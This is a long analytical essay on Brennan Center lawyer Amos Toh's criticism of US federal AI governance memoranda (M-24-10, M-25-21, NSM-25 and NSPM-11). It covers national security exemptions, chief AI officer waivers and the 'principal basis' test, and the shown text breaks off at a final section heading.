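# Amos Toh on national security exemptions and weak oversight in US government AI rules

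## Amos Toh and the federal rules he criticises

Amos Toh is a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. He argues that the US government wrote sensible safeguards for its own use of artificial intelligence but let the agencies with the most power over people's rights avoid them. National security work falls outside the main rules, and other agencies can exempt themselves through waivers and definitions. Secrecy and weak internal oversight make both kinds of exemption hard for outsiders to see.

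The Brennan Center's staff biography, *Amos Toh*, lists him as senior counsel and manager in its Liberty and National Security Program. Before that, he was the senior researcher on AI and human rights at Human Rights Watch, where he led investigations into AI that degraded public services and exploited workers. From 2015 to 2019, he was legal advisor to the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression. He studied law at New York University and the National University of Singapore.

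Four texts make this argument, but Toh speaks for himself alone in only one, a 2024 radio interview with Federal News Network, which covers the federal workforce. He wrote two others with colleagues. *The Nuts and Bolts of Enforcing AI Guardrails*, written with Ivey Dyson, appeared on the law and policy site Just Security on 30 May 2024. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a longer policy report, followed in March 2026. The earliest text is the comments that the Brennan Center (2023) sent to the White House on 5 December 2023. Faiza Patel, a senior program director, signed them, and Toh's name is not on them.

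Authorship matters most for the criticism that the rules exclude national security systems. Toh did not raise this exclusion in the interview, where he named waivers and definitions as the two main ways for an agency to escape the rules. The criticism comes from the institution's comments and the two pieces he co-wrote.

### Two tracks for government AI

The rules Amos Toh criticises go back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Under the order, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies and reviews their budgets, would write the rules for agencies' ordinary use of AI. A separate national security memorandum would govern AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes government information systems used for intelligence activities.

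OMB published draft rules on 1 November 2023, took public comments, and issued the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. Biden did not sign the national security memorandum, NSM-25, until 24 October. For almost seven months, OMB's track had detailed rules while the national security track had only existing policy. OMB acknowledged the gap in a footnote, saying that other policy governed national security systems and citing the Defense Department's strategy for responsible AI, the intelligence agencies' ethics principles and the directive on autonomous weapons. Toh and Dyson wrote during this interval, so when they called the coming memorandum "likely weaker" in Just Security, they were making a prediction about a text nobody outside government had read.

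Which track applies depends on the AI system as well as the agency using it. OMB excluded any AI used as a component of a national security system, whichever agency ran it. It also exempted the intelligence community, the bodies that US law designates as intelligence agencies, from M-24-10's main safeguards, though it encouraged them to adopt those safeguards. The Defense Department got a narrower exemption, which spared it from listing its AI uses individually. For uses outside national security systems, it still had to apply the safeguards and publish aggregate figures.

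### How M-24-10 worked

M-24-10 covered new and existing AI that agencies developed, bought or used, and OMB defined AI broadly. A system counted however simple it was, even if a human oversaw its output. The memo excluded software that only follows rules written by people, basic research, and AI products that an agency was examining as a regulator. It applied to independent regulatory agencies, which Executive Order 14110 had left out of its definition of an agency.

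Most of the obligations applied only to rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. Crowell & Moring's law firm summary, *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI* (2024), defines both. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity that had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunity or access to critical government services. It was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. In an appendix, OMB listed uses it presumed to qualify, including identifying or tracking individuals for law enforcement, hiring and firing, controlling dams and electrical grids, and carrying out the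 medical functions of medical devices.

For AI in either class OMB laid down what it called minimum practices. Before using a system, an agency had to complete an impact assessment, a written review of three matters:

- the system's purpose and expected benefit, with metrics where possible;
- its risks, including the ways it might fail in the hands of real users and who would bear the harm;
- the quality of the data behind it, including where the data came from and whether they represented the people concerned.

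The agency then had to test the system in conditions close to actual use. Someone who had not helped develop the system had to review the results. If the system was rights-impacting, the agency also had to check whether its performance differed significantly between demographic groups, mitigate unlawful discrimination, and consult the communities the system would affect.

The duties continued after deployment. Agencies had to monitor the system for declining performance and changes in its effect on people, and repeat the real-world testing in a human review at least once a year. They had to train operators, add human oversight to decisions with significant consequences, and describe the system publicly in plain language. For rights-impacting systems, they also had to notify people when AI led to a decision against them, provide a route to human review and, where practicable, let people opt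 out in favour of a human. An agency that could not meet the practices by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the AI, unless OMB granted an extension of up to one year or the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

The arrangement depended on the chief AI officer. Every agency had to name one within 60 days and could give the job to an existing official, such as the chief information officer. In the large departments, the officer had to be at senior executive level. The officer advised the head of the agency on AI, kept the list of its AI uses and wrote its plan for complying with M-24-10. The same person had to promote AI and remove barriers to its adoption, run the programme for managing its risks, and decide who could skip which safeguard.

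### What Toh praised

Toh supports these safeguards but objects to the ways agencies can avoid them. He told Federal News Network that M-24-10 was "one of the most robust frameworks" for regulating how federal agencies use AI. He singled out the impact assessment because it makes an agency weigh expected benefits against harms to civil liberties and ask whether AI suits the task better than a method without AI. He also approved of the requirements for continuing monitoring, training, human oversight, public notice and a right to opt out.

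In Just Security, Toh and Dyson describe in more detail what a good assessment would involve, using facial recognition as their example. They argue that agency staff should compare error rates across racial groups and then test the software on blurry images and in poor light. Staff should also, they write, ask what happens to a person affected by an error when the appeals process is already overstretched, and whether the money would do more good repairing an existing benefits programme. Toh and Dyson saw M-24-10 as a "fundamental shift" for agencies that had too often put operational concerns ahead of rights.

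Some of this praise is more generous than the text of M-24-10 warrants. OMB wrote that agencies should show AI to be better suited than the alternatives, but only where they could not quantify its benefit. It also wrote that agencies "should", not "must", forgo AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks. The opt-out applied only to rights-impacting AI, and agencies did not have to offer it where they used AI solely to investigate crime or detect fraud. Toh was most worried about law enforcement, where he told Federal News Network he had "great concern" about waivers, but agencies could already omit the opt-out from much of that work without a waiver.

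### Inventories and their basis in law

Much of what the public can learn about government AI comes from use-case inventories, which are agencies' lists of their own AI uses. The practice began with an executive order under the first Trump administration, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Congress then required the inventories by law in section 7225 of the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. Under M-24-10, each agency had to update its inventory at least annually, send it to OMB and post a public version. From 2024, it also had to mark which uses were rights-impacting or safety-impacting and explain how it was managing the risks.

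The same Act exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence community from the inventory duty. OMB could not have removed that exemption, so complaints about this secrecy belong with Congress. But the executive branch chose to exclude intelligence agencies and national security systems from impact assessments and testing. The Brennan Center pointed out in its comments on the draft that the Act excuses intelligence agencies only from publishing inventories and does not mention national security systems.

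### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

The full set of practices Toh had praised was binding for about four months. The deadline for the minimum practices was 1 December 2024, and President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 the following month. Brookings notes that revocation did not by itself undo what agencies had done under the order. M-24-10 stayed in place while the new administration reviewed it under Executive Order 14179 of 23 January 2025. On 3 April OMB rescinded the memo and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21.

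The administration said it changed the rules to help agencies adopt AI faster. In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". The new rules still closely resemble the old ones. Anex-Reis, an outside analyst, found "more overlap than I expected" when interviewed for *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

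OMB kept chief AI officers, inventories, impact assessments, testing before deployment, monitoring, human oversight and a route to appeal. It dropped several other protections but kept the provisions Toh and the Brennan Center object to because they let agencies avoid the rules: the waivers, the principal basis test and the exclusions for national security systems and the intelligence community. It also replaced the categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI with a single category, "high-impact AI". Anex-Reis expected this to make the rules easier for agencies to apply, since they have only one determination to make.

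Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, compared the two memoranda practice by practice. The newer memorandum drops the opt-out, along with the separate duties to give the public plain-language notice, to tell people when AI has led to a decision against them, and to look for and correct inequitable results. Small, time-limited pilot projects no longer have to meet the minimum practices in full. Langevin describes the overall shift as one from preventing discrimination to offering remedies afterwards. That is broadly right, although an impact assessment must still describe any planned steps against unlawful discrimination, and the official who accepts the risk must now sign it.

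Toh and Dyson had warned in Just Security that rules resting on presidential authority would not last, and that legislation would be "much harder to undo or de-fund than an executive order". These changes partly support that prediction. A statute requires the inventories, as well as the public compliance plans that agencies must file every two years until 2036, and both survived. The opt-out and the notice to individuals rested only on OMB's memorandum and disappeared within about a year of its publication. But the new administration kept the impact assessment and the office of chief AI officer, although Congress had enacted neither. Without a statute to protect these safeguards, the new White House could decide which ones to keep.

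M-25-21 remained the governing text in 2026. On 9 July 2026, the White House list of OMB memoranda still included it and showed no replacement. A later AI memorandum, M-26-04 of 11 December 2025, covers "unbiased AI principles". Officials were still using the high-impact category that autumn. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that on 30 September an inspector general told the Small Business Administration to classify its high-impact uses better and set up an AI governance board. A month earlier, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the government's personnel office had advised that some uses of AI in hiring probably fall outside the category that needs closer risk management.

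Trump left NSM-25, the national security memorandum, in place for more than a year, then replaced it in June 2026 with his own, NSPM-11. The new memorandum calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), presses national security agencies to speed up.

| Date | Track | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Inventories | Congress passes the Advancing American AI Act |
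| October 2023 | Both | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 1 November 2023 | OMB | OMB publishes its draft memorandum |
| 28 March 2024 | OMB | OMB issues M-24-10 |
| 24 October 2024 | National security | Biden issues NSM-25 |
| 1 December 2024 | OMB | Deadline for M-24-10's minimum practices |
| January 2025 | Both | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 and orders a review of policies made under it |
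| 3 April 2025 | OMB | OMB replaces M-24-10 with M-25-21 |
| 3 April 2026 | OMB | Deadline for agencies to document M-25-21's minimum practices |
| 5 June 2026 | National security | Trump replaces NSM-25 with NSPM-11 |

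## The exclusion of national security and intelligence uses

M-24-10's exclusions for national security systems and the intelligence community use terms that Congress had already defined for other purposes. Much of the dispute between the Brennan Center and OMB is about how broadly those definitions apply.

### What counts as a national security system

The definition is in title 44 of the U.S. Code, at section 3552(b)(6). An information system that an agency runs, or that a contractor runs for it, qualifies if its function, operation or use:

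- involves intelligence activities;
- involves cryptologic activities related to national security;
- involves command and control of military forces;
- involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system; or
- is critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions.

A system also qualifies if it is under constant protection by procedures for classified defence or foreign policy information.

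Congress included one express limit, which excludes routine administrative and business systems, such as those for payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. It applies only to the last item in the list, systems critical to a mission. Congress did not similarly narrow the phrase "involves intelligence activities" or specify how large a part intelligence work must play. The same five grounds appear in an earlier section on information security in the U.S. Code (2011). Congress wrote the definition to settle who should secure which government computers, and Biden used it in his executive order to determine which AI would get safeguards for people's rights.

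The intelligence community exemption depends on the agency using the AI. Title 50 of the U.S. Code (2023) lists full-time intelligence agencies like the CIA and the National Security Agency. It also lists the "intelligence elements" of bodies that mostly do other work, such as the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Coast Guard. An AI tool that sorted job applications at the CIA might therefore be exempt from the minimum practices even if it were not part of a national security system. A department with no intelligence arm could be exempt from M-24-10 altogether when using a tool built into a system with an intelligence use.

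### The Brennan Center's argument

In its 2023 comments, the Brennan Center first examined the phrase "involves intelligence activities". It read the phrase together with Executive Order 12333, the 1981 order that governs US intelligence work, and concluded that the phrase covers every system the intelligence community uses to collect, keep, analyse or share data. The community includes bodies that work mainly inside the country, notably the FBI and parts of the Department of Homeland Security. The Center therefore argued that a wide range of tools that directly affect people in the United States would escape basic testing and risk management.

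The paper's main example was the FBI's facial recognition programme, which draws on billions of face images and serves both criminal investigations and intelligence work. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, had criticised the programme repeatedly. In 2016 it found that the FBI had not tested accuracy in common conditions of use or checked for false positives. In 2021 it found that the FBI had no system for tracking agents' use of outside facial recognition tools. By 2023 the FBI still did not require training for agents using outside services such as Clearview AI, and 95 percent of them had none. The example fits the paper's argument because M-24-10 required the kind of realistic testing and operator training that the FBI had lacked.

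The other main example was Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis, which monitors social media for domestic intelligence. The Center reported that the office used an AI tool called Tangles to constantly scrape the web and build detailed profiles of people. During the racial justice protests of 2020, the office compiled dossiers on protesters from social media and other sources. The department's lawyers found that staff did not adequately understand which speech the law protects. In 2022, the department's inspector general found that the office lacked comprehensive policies for protecting privacy when it collected public information. By 2023, the office was also developing AI analysis tools for the law enforcement parts of the department.

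These findings show that the two bodies had weak controls over intrusive work, but not that M-24-10 would have fixed those controls. The Center also did not say that AI produced the protest dossiers.

A day after the Center filed its comments, Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union made a similar argument in written evidence to a Senate forum. In *Statement of Patrick Toomey*, Toomey (2023) objected to a "two-tiered approach" and gave an example from the border. Homeland Security's Automated Targeting System applies secret rules to personal data to judge whether travellers pose a threat, and its results can lead to long detentions, searches and visa denials. Toomey accepted that some uses might need different rules, but wanted the government to justify each exception by a specific national security need. The Brennan Center likewise asked for "comparable" protections, which need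 not be identical to OMB's. Both objected to exempting whole institutions and classes of system in advance.

### Whether all of the FBI is exempt

The Center's argument is weakest on the FBI, because the statute covers only the Bureau's intelligence elements. The Center acknowledged this in a footnote but argued, citing the websites of the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence, that both in practice treat the entire Bureau as part of the intelligence community. On that reading, M-24-10's minimum practices would not have applied to any part of the FBI.

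The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, did not apply the rules that way. In its plan for complying with M-24-10, the department said it was working towards a final facial recognition policy that would incorporate OMB's guidance. FedScoop reported that the department's 2025 inventory listed 50 FBI uses of AI, up from 19 a year earlier. According to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*, the department classed nine of the FBI's uses as high-impact, including facial recognition.

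The FBI as a whole was therefore not exempt in practice. A narrower concern remains. The FBI uses facial recognition for intelligence as well as criminal cases, and a public inventory entry for the technology does not show which rules govern its intelligence use. The department also acknowledged that the inventory was incomplete because it had withheld restricted information. Homeland Security's intelligence office is the stronger example because it is clearly part of the intelligence community.

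### OMB's reply

OMB answered the public comments in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), released the day it issued M-24-10. It acknowledged the fear that an agency could exempt a law enforcement or immigration system by citing a trivial national security purpose, but it kept the exclusions and gave several reasons.

OMB excluded national security systems mainly because the president had already done so. Section 10.1(i) of Executive Order 14110 directed that OMB's guidance "shall not apply" to AI used as a component of a national security system. The order left such AI to a forthcoming memorandum, which was to require "specific AI assurance and risk-management practices". OMB added that agencies could not lightly designate systems as national security systems, because federal law "defines and limits" the grounds for doing so. It also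 pointed to existing rules, including National Security Directive 42 and National Security Memorandum 8, that impose governance requirements and strict cybersecurity controls on these systems. OMB noted that the Advancing American AI Act does not apply to the intelligence community.

OMB could not have met the demand to bring national security systems under M-24-10 itself, because it could not override the president's executive order. But the Brennan Center had acknowledged the order in its comments, and it objected to the separate track the order created. OMB explained that the president had chosen that track but did not defend the choice.

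The order does less to explain the exemption for the intelligence community, because the passage OMB quoted concerns systems and does not mention agencies. OMB relied on the limits of the 2022 Act to exempt the agencies. But in the same document it also based M-24-10 on the AI in Government Act of 2020 and on its long-standing power over federal information policy. It did not explain why those powers could not support safeguards for intelligence agencies' AI outside national security systems.

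OMB's other points do not resolve most of the Center's concern. The statute limits the designation, but its express exception for routine business systems does not apply to the intelligence ground on which the Center relied. Cybersecurity controls protect a system from intruders but do not measure whether it misidentifies Black people more often than white people. OMB also recorded a request to clarify the position of "dual-use systems", which serve both national security and other purposes, but did not answer it, although this was the most important question for FBI facial recognition.

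### NSM-25 and the prediction of weaker rules

Two months after this reply, Toh and Dyson predicted in Just Security that the separate memorandum would probably be weaker than OMB's rules. The White House drafted the memorandum in secret but published most of it, withholding a classified annex. In *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) ordered officials to produce a public framework "as consistent as possible" with OMB's policies, to the extent feasible and appropriate.

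NSM-25 applied to the intelligence community and to almost any agency using AI in a national security system, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The detailed rules were in the accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which covered only AI used as a component of such a system. That wording may have left a small gap, because an intelligence agency's AI outside a national security system fell under M-24-10, whose minimum practices did not bind intelligence agencies.

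The framework prohibited agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose to:

- profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of legally protected rights;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex, disability or religion;
- infer a person's emotional state, except for a "lawful and justified reason";
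- infer traits such as religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status or entry to the country;
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without adequate warning to readers;
- remove human control from actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons.

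Other uses were permitted but counted as high-impact, which made them subject to a set of minimum practices. A use was high-impact if the AI's output served as a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights, privacy or safety. Uses presumed to be high-impact included real-time biometric tracking for military or police action, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and work on sensitive chemical, biological or nuclear materials. The category also included every activity on M-24-10's list of presumed uses, if it took place in the United States, affected US persons or concerned immigration. Autonomous weapons stayed under a separate Defense Department directive.

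This coverage addressed much of the Brennan Center's 2023 complaint. Faiza Patel, who had signed the comments, wrote in Just Security's collection of expert reactions that the high-impact rules covered facial recognition and social media monitoring within the United States. After a first reading, she thought the safeguards broadly resembled OMB's. Agencies had 180 days to begin assessing impacts, testing systems in realistic conditions, checking for significant differences in performance between demographic groups, and training operators.

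Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology official, went further in the same collection. He thought the documents were "more forceful about protections for people than what is strictly required" and welcomed the idea of prohibited uses, which M-24-10 did not have. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, by contrast, worried that the categories could unduly limit national security work and wanted officials to keep reviewing them.

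In *The Business of Military AI*, Toh and Ayoub judged the result "weaker in several respects" than OMB's rules. Among other criticisms, they argue that the prohibitions have too many caveats. The military could, they say, interpret the exception for a "lawful and justified reason" to permit emotion recognition in combat, although critics regard the technique as unreliable. The wording of several other prohibitions supports their criticism. Patel pointed out that agencies can usually find some reason besides a person's speech for targeting them, which would defeat a ban on targeting "solely" for speech. The bans on "unlawfully" suppressing speech or disadvantaging people add little to existing law. The rules on immigration decisions and nuclear weapons are firmer.

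Toh and Ayoub also criticize the framework's standard of evidence. They quote OMB's memo M-24-10 as requiring impact assessments to rest on "specific metrics and qualitative analysis", whereas the framework asked for metrics or qualitative analysis "as appropriate". They conclude that parts of the Defense Department could opt out of providing evidence and deploy unproven systems. That reading is possible, but "as appropriate" could also mean that an agency chooses which kind of evidence to provide. The framework also said the analysis should demonstrate an expected benefit and show that AI suits the task better than the alternatives, a comparison that M-24-10 required only in some cases. The two texts therefore differ less on this point than Toh and Ayoub suggest.

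The framework differed more from M-24-10 in its protections for people harmed by a mistake. It offered comparable notice and human review only to federal personnel and job applicants. Toomey called the lack of notice and redress for everyone else "a huge hole", and Toh and Ayoub make a similar criticism. The rules were therefore weaker, as predicted, in the protections an individual could use, but the prediction did not include a published list of banned uses or safeguards so close to OMB's.

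### What NSPM-11 changed

In March 2026, while the Trump administration was reviewing NSM-25, Toh and Ayoub urged the White House to close the memorandum's loopholes and bring it closer to OMB's rules. They warned that the administration might weaken it instead. On 5 June Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which on an ordinary reading includes the framework. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), contains few of the framework's specific safeguards.

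| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | Text of NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine listed uses | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | A definition and a list of presumed cases | No such category |
| Impact assessments | Mandatory for high-impact uses | No requirement |
| Testing | Realistic testing, with checks for bias | Testing of security and function, with no mention of demographic groups |
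| Waivers | From individual safeguards | From the duty to end certain contracts |
| Inventories | Annual list of high-impact uses | No requirement |
| Reports | On waivers and internal oversight | On contract waivers; a later policy is to set other reporting duties |
| Responsible officials | Chief AI officers, governance boards, privacy and civil liberties officers | Commanders, directors and agency heads |

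The safeguards could return through a later policy. NSPM-11 gave the director of OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue rules for AI in national security systems. The rules should be as consistent as possible with M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". This resembles Toh and Ayoub's recommendation that the two tracks match more closely. But M-25-21 offers less protection than M-24-10 did, and the phrase "to the extent appropriate" allows the drafters to depart even from M-25-21. In 2024 OMB had defended the exclusion partly by pointing to a memorandum that would require specific practices. With NSPM-11, the White House removed those practices before their replacement was ready.

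The new prohibitions are broad but depend heavily on other law. A ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance still allows any surveillance that is both authorized and lawful. The ban on AI that embeds ideological bias has no close equivalent in NSM-25, but NSPM-11 does not define ideological bias. Agencies must also use AI consistently with the Constitution and with laws protecting "the privacy of American citizens".

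The chain of command enforces these obligations. Commanders and agency heads are accountable for meeting them, but the memorandum sets no penalty for officials who fail to do so. Its explicit sanction applies to companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads must end contracts with these companies as far as the law permits. They may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Like the framework, NSPM-11 gives people harmed by an agency's AI no right to sue. Agencies still have privacy and civil liberties officers where a statute requires them, but these officers no longer have the AI duties that the framework gave them.

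### The case for speed and the case against

The administration argues that the old rules held back tools that soldiers and intelligence officers needed. In NSPM-11, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for dependence on single vendors, while competitors adopted military AI with little regard for oversight or civil liberties. The accompanying White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that AI can protect troops and make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians. It calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates".

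Delay can be deadly in war, so the argument is a serious one, but neither document identifies a system that NSM-25 delayed or a safeguard that caused the delay. The fact sheet reports that in May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to deploy their technology on classified networks. NSM-25 was still in force then. Adoption might have been faster without it, but the rules had not prevented a large expansion. Biden's memorandum had itself told agencies to speed up the approval of AI for national security systems.

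The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objects mainly to the missing framework. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC argues that officials now have a general duty to respect rights but little instruction on how to do it. It also objects to the references to "American citizens", since constitutional and privacy protections extend to noncitizens in the United States. The memorandum cannot remove those protections, and it separately requires compliance with the Constitution, but the wording could still influence which people an agency considers when it writes its own rules.

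Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) likewise describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Two former officials see less of a break, and both find value in the memorandum's approach to accountability in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of essays for the Council on Foreign Relations. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, finds "more continuity than change" because both presidents made human commanders responsible for AI. But he doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out the policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards.

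Horowitz is right about the shared principle of human responsibility, but EPIC's criticism is about the procedures for applying it, most of which NSPM-11 removed. Nguyen sees another problem in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring its use for domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance but does not settle who decides what is lawful, and Nguyen wants Congress to write the limit into statute.

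## Waivers and the definition of covered AI

An agency that could not claim a national security exemption could still avoid M-24-10's minimum practices in two ways. Its chief AI officer could waive one or more of the practices for a particular system. The agency could also find that the AI's output was not a principal basis for a decision or action, which usually excused the system from all the practices.

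### How a waiver worked

A waiver covered a specific AI application, or a group of closely related ones with substantially identical risks. OMB accepted two grounds for a waiver: the practice would leave people's safety or rights in more danger overall, or it would be an "unacceptable impediment" to operations that were critical for the agency. Only the agency's chief AI officer could grant a waiver, after coordinating with other relevant officials and assessing the risks of that system in its setting. The officer had to put the decision in writing and, within 30 days, send OMB the waiver's scope, justification and supporting evidence.

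An agency's own officer could approve a waiver without OMB's permission, and waivers had no end date. The agency had to certify each year that a waiver was still valid, and the officer had to reassess it if the conditions of use changed significantly. OMB was stricter with agencies that only wanted more time to comply. They had to apply to OMB for an extension before 15 October 2024, explain how they would limit the risks in the meantime and submit a plan for full compliance. OMB would not renew an extension.

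An officer could waive the right to opt out in favour of a human on separate, looser grounds, by showing either that the human alternative would be less fair or that offering one would cause the agency "undue hardship".

### The principal basis test

OMB did not define "principal basis", although most of M-24-10's protections depended on the phrase. The wording "a principal basis" suggests that a decision can have more than one, so an agency could not avoid the protections merely because a person also considered other evidence. The text gives little other guidance. If a caseworker reads a fraud score, interviews the claimant and then stops the payment, two careful officials could disagree about whether the score was a principal basis.

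Elsewhere in the memo, OMB defined the risks of AI to include cases where a system "merely informs" a decision. It recognised that such systems could do harm but did not require the minimum practices for them.

The procedure for deciding that AI fell outside the definitions depended on whether the use appeared on OMB's list of presumed uses. For a listed use, only the chief AI officer could make that decision. The officer needed a documented risk assessment, had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days, and had to reassess it if circumstances changed. The agency also had to publish a summary. For an unlisted use, the agency still had to check the AI against the definitions, but OMB set no comparable procedure for concluding that the safeguards did not apply. Toh told Federal News Network that chief AI officers make this judgement, which is accurate for listed uses, but OMB named no official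 to make it for unlisted ones.

### Toh's objection and OMB's reply

In the same interview, Toh called the criteria "highly subjective and potentially also overbroad". The second ground for a waiver supports his criticism. OMB did not say how much cost or delay makes an impediment unacceptable, or which operations are critical. Toh expected agencies to seek waivers for "critical law enforcement imperatives". An investigative agency can plausibly call most of its casework critical, and every safeguard takes staff time. The officer did have to justify the waiver in writing, with evidence, so ordinary inconvenience should not have been enough, but whether this requirement restrained anyone would depend on who read the justification.

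Commenters on OMB's draft had already raised this complaint, and suggested publishing waiver requests, reviewing waivers periodically, limiting their duration or abolishing them. OMB responded by adding the yearly certification and a public summary of each waiver with its justification. An agency with no waivers had to say so publicly. OMB did not adopt a time limit or abolish waivers.

With these additions, outsiders could learn that a waiver existed, but nobody outside the agency had to approve it. According to OMB, the chief AI officer who granted a waiver also certified it each year. OMB received the reports but had no duty to review them, and it gave people affected by a waiver no way to contest it. It told commenters that it had "multiple methods" of overseeing agencies but declined to commit to particular penalties, such as withholding budget approval. Agencies could also omit from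 the summaries anything that law or government-wide policy prevented them from releasing. In Just Security, Toh and Dyson asked OMB to scrutinise waivers and narrow the grounds for them if it found abuse. They wanted Congress to restrict waivers by law and tighten what they called the "porous definition" of covered AI.

### The New York City comparison

Toh and Dyson supported their argument with evidence from New York City, where a law in force since July 2023 requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers using identical software could therefore have different obligations, depending on how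 each described its hiring process.

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined the law's results in a random sample of 391 employers, drawn from a list made up largely of firms that had hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job listings as an applicant would, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked employers what the search had missed. They found 18 employers with published audits, or 4.6 percent, and 13 with the notice to applicants that the law requires.

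Toh and Dyson wrote that the researchers "attributed" the low figure to employers' discretion, but the researchers wrote only that discretion could explain it. They listed seven possible reasons for a missing document. An employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that the law did not cover its tool. It might still be looking for an auditor, or might have withheld an unfavourable audit. It might have sent its notice to applicants privately, or posted the documents where the students could not find them. The researchers called this uncertainty "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with missing documents is exempt or breaking the law.

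Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. That is consistent with Toh and Dyson's explanation, but some of the 23 may not have used a hiring tool. A companion study also found evidence of outright non-compliance. Auditors described clients who had paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to publish it. Publishing evidence of bias could expose an employer to a discrimination claim, while ignoring the city's law carried little risk. According to DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement and judged it "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

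The study therefore cannot show how many audits were missing because employers used their discretion, and it offers no evidence about waivers. It does show that nobody else can measure compliance when an organisation decides privately whether a rule applies to it. The same problem applies to federal AI outside OMB's list of presumed uses, where an agency could also make that decision privately. It applies less to listed uses, because agencies had to report and publish those decisions and New York employers did not.

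### Whether an agency should ever skip the impact assessment

Toh told Federal News Network that some disclosure duties are arguably waivable where the information is genuinely sensitive. He sees the impact assessment as different, because an agency that skips it may harm people on a large scale without knowing it. In an emergency, he said, the agency could write a shorter assessment first and a fuller one once the situation was less urgent.

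The best argument against Toh concerns emergencies in which even a short delay is harmful. Suppose a wildfire is moving towards a town, and an agency has access to a model that forecasts its path. The vendor might need days to supply the training data details the assessment requires, but evacuation planners need a forecast within the hour. An official who fills in the form in ten minutes will learn little, and the completed form may give colleagues more confidence in the model than it deserves. On this view, it is more honest for the agency to waive the assessment openly than to complete a token one.

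But M-24-10 required a written risk assessment before any waiver, so the agency could not lawfully have skipped all analysis. If officials had time to assess the risks of following the safeguard, they probably had time to record what the model was for, how it might fail and who would check its output. Waiving the impact assessment also weakened the independent review, because the reviewer was supposed to work from the completed assessment.

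Toh therefore argues persuasively that some assessment should always come first. His proposal would still have required a rule change, since OMB set minimum contents for every assessment and provided no emergency version. It would also have needed a deadline for the fuller assessment, because M-24-10 set none after a waiver and a temporary emergency could have led to a permanent exemption.

### Whether a safeguard can increase risk

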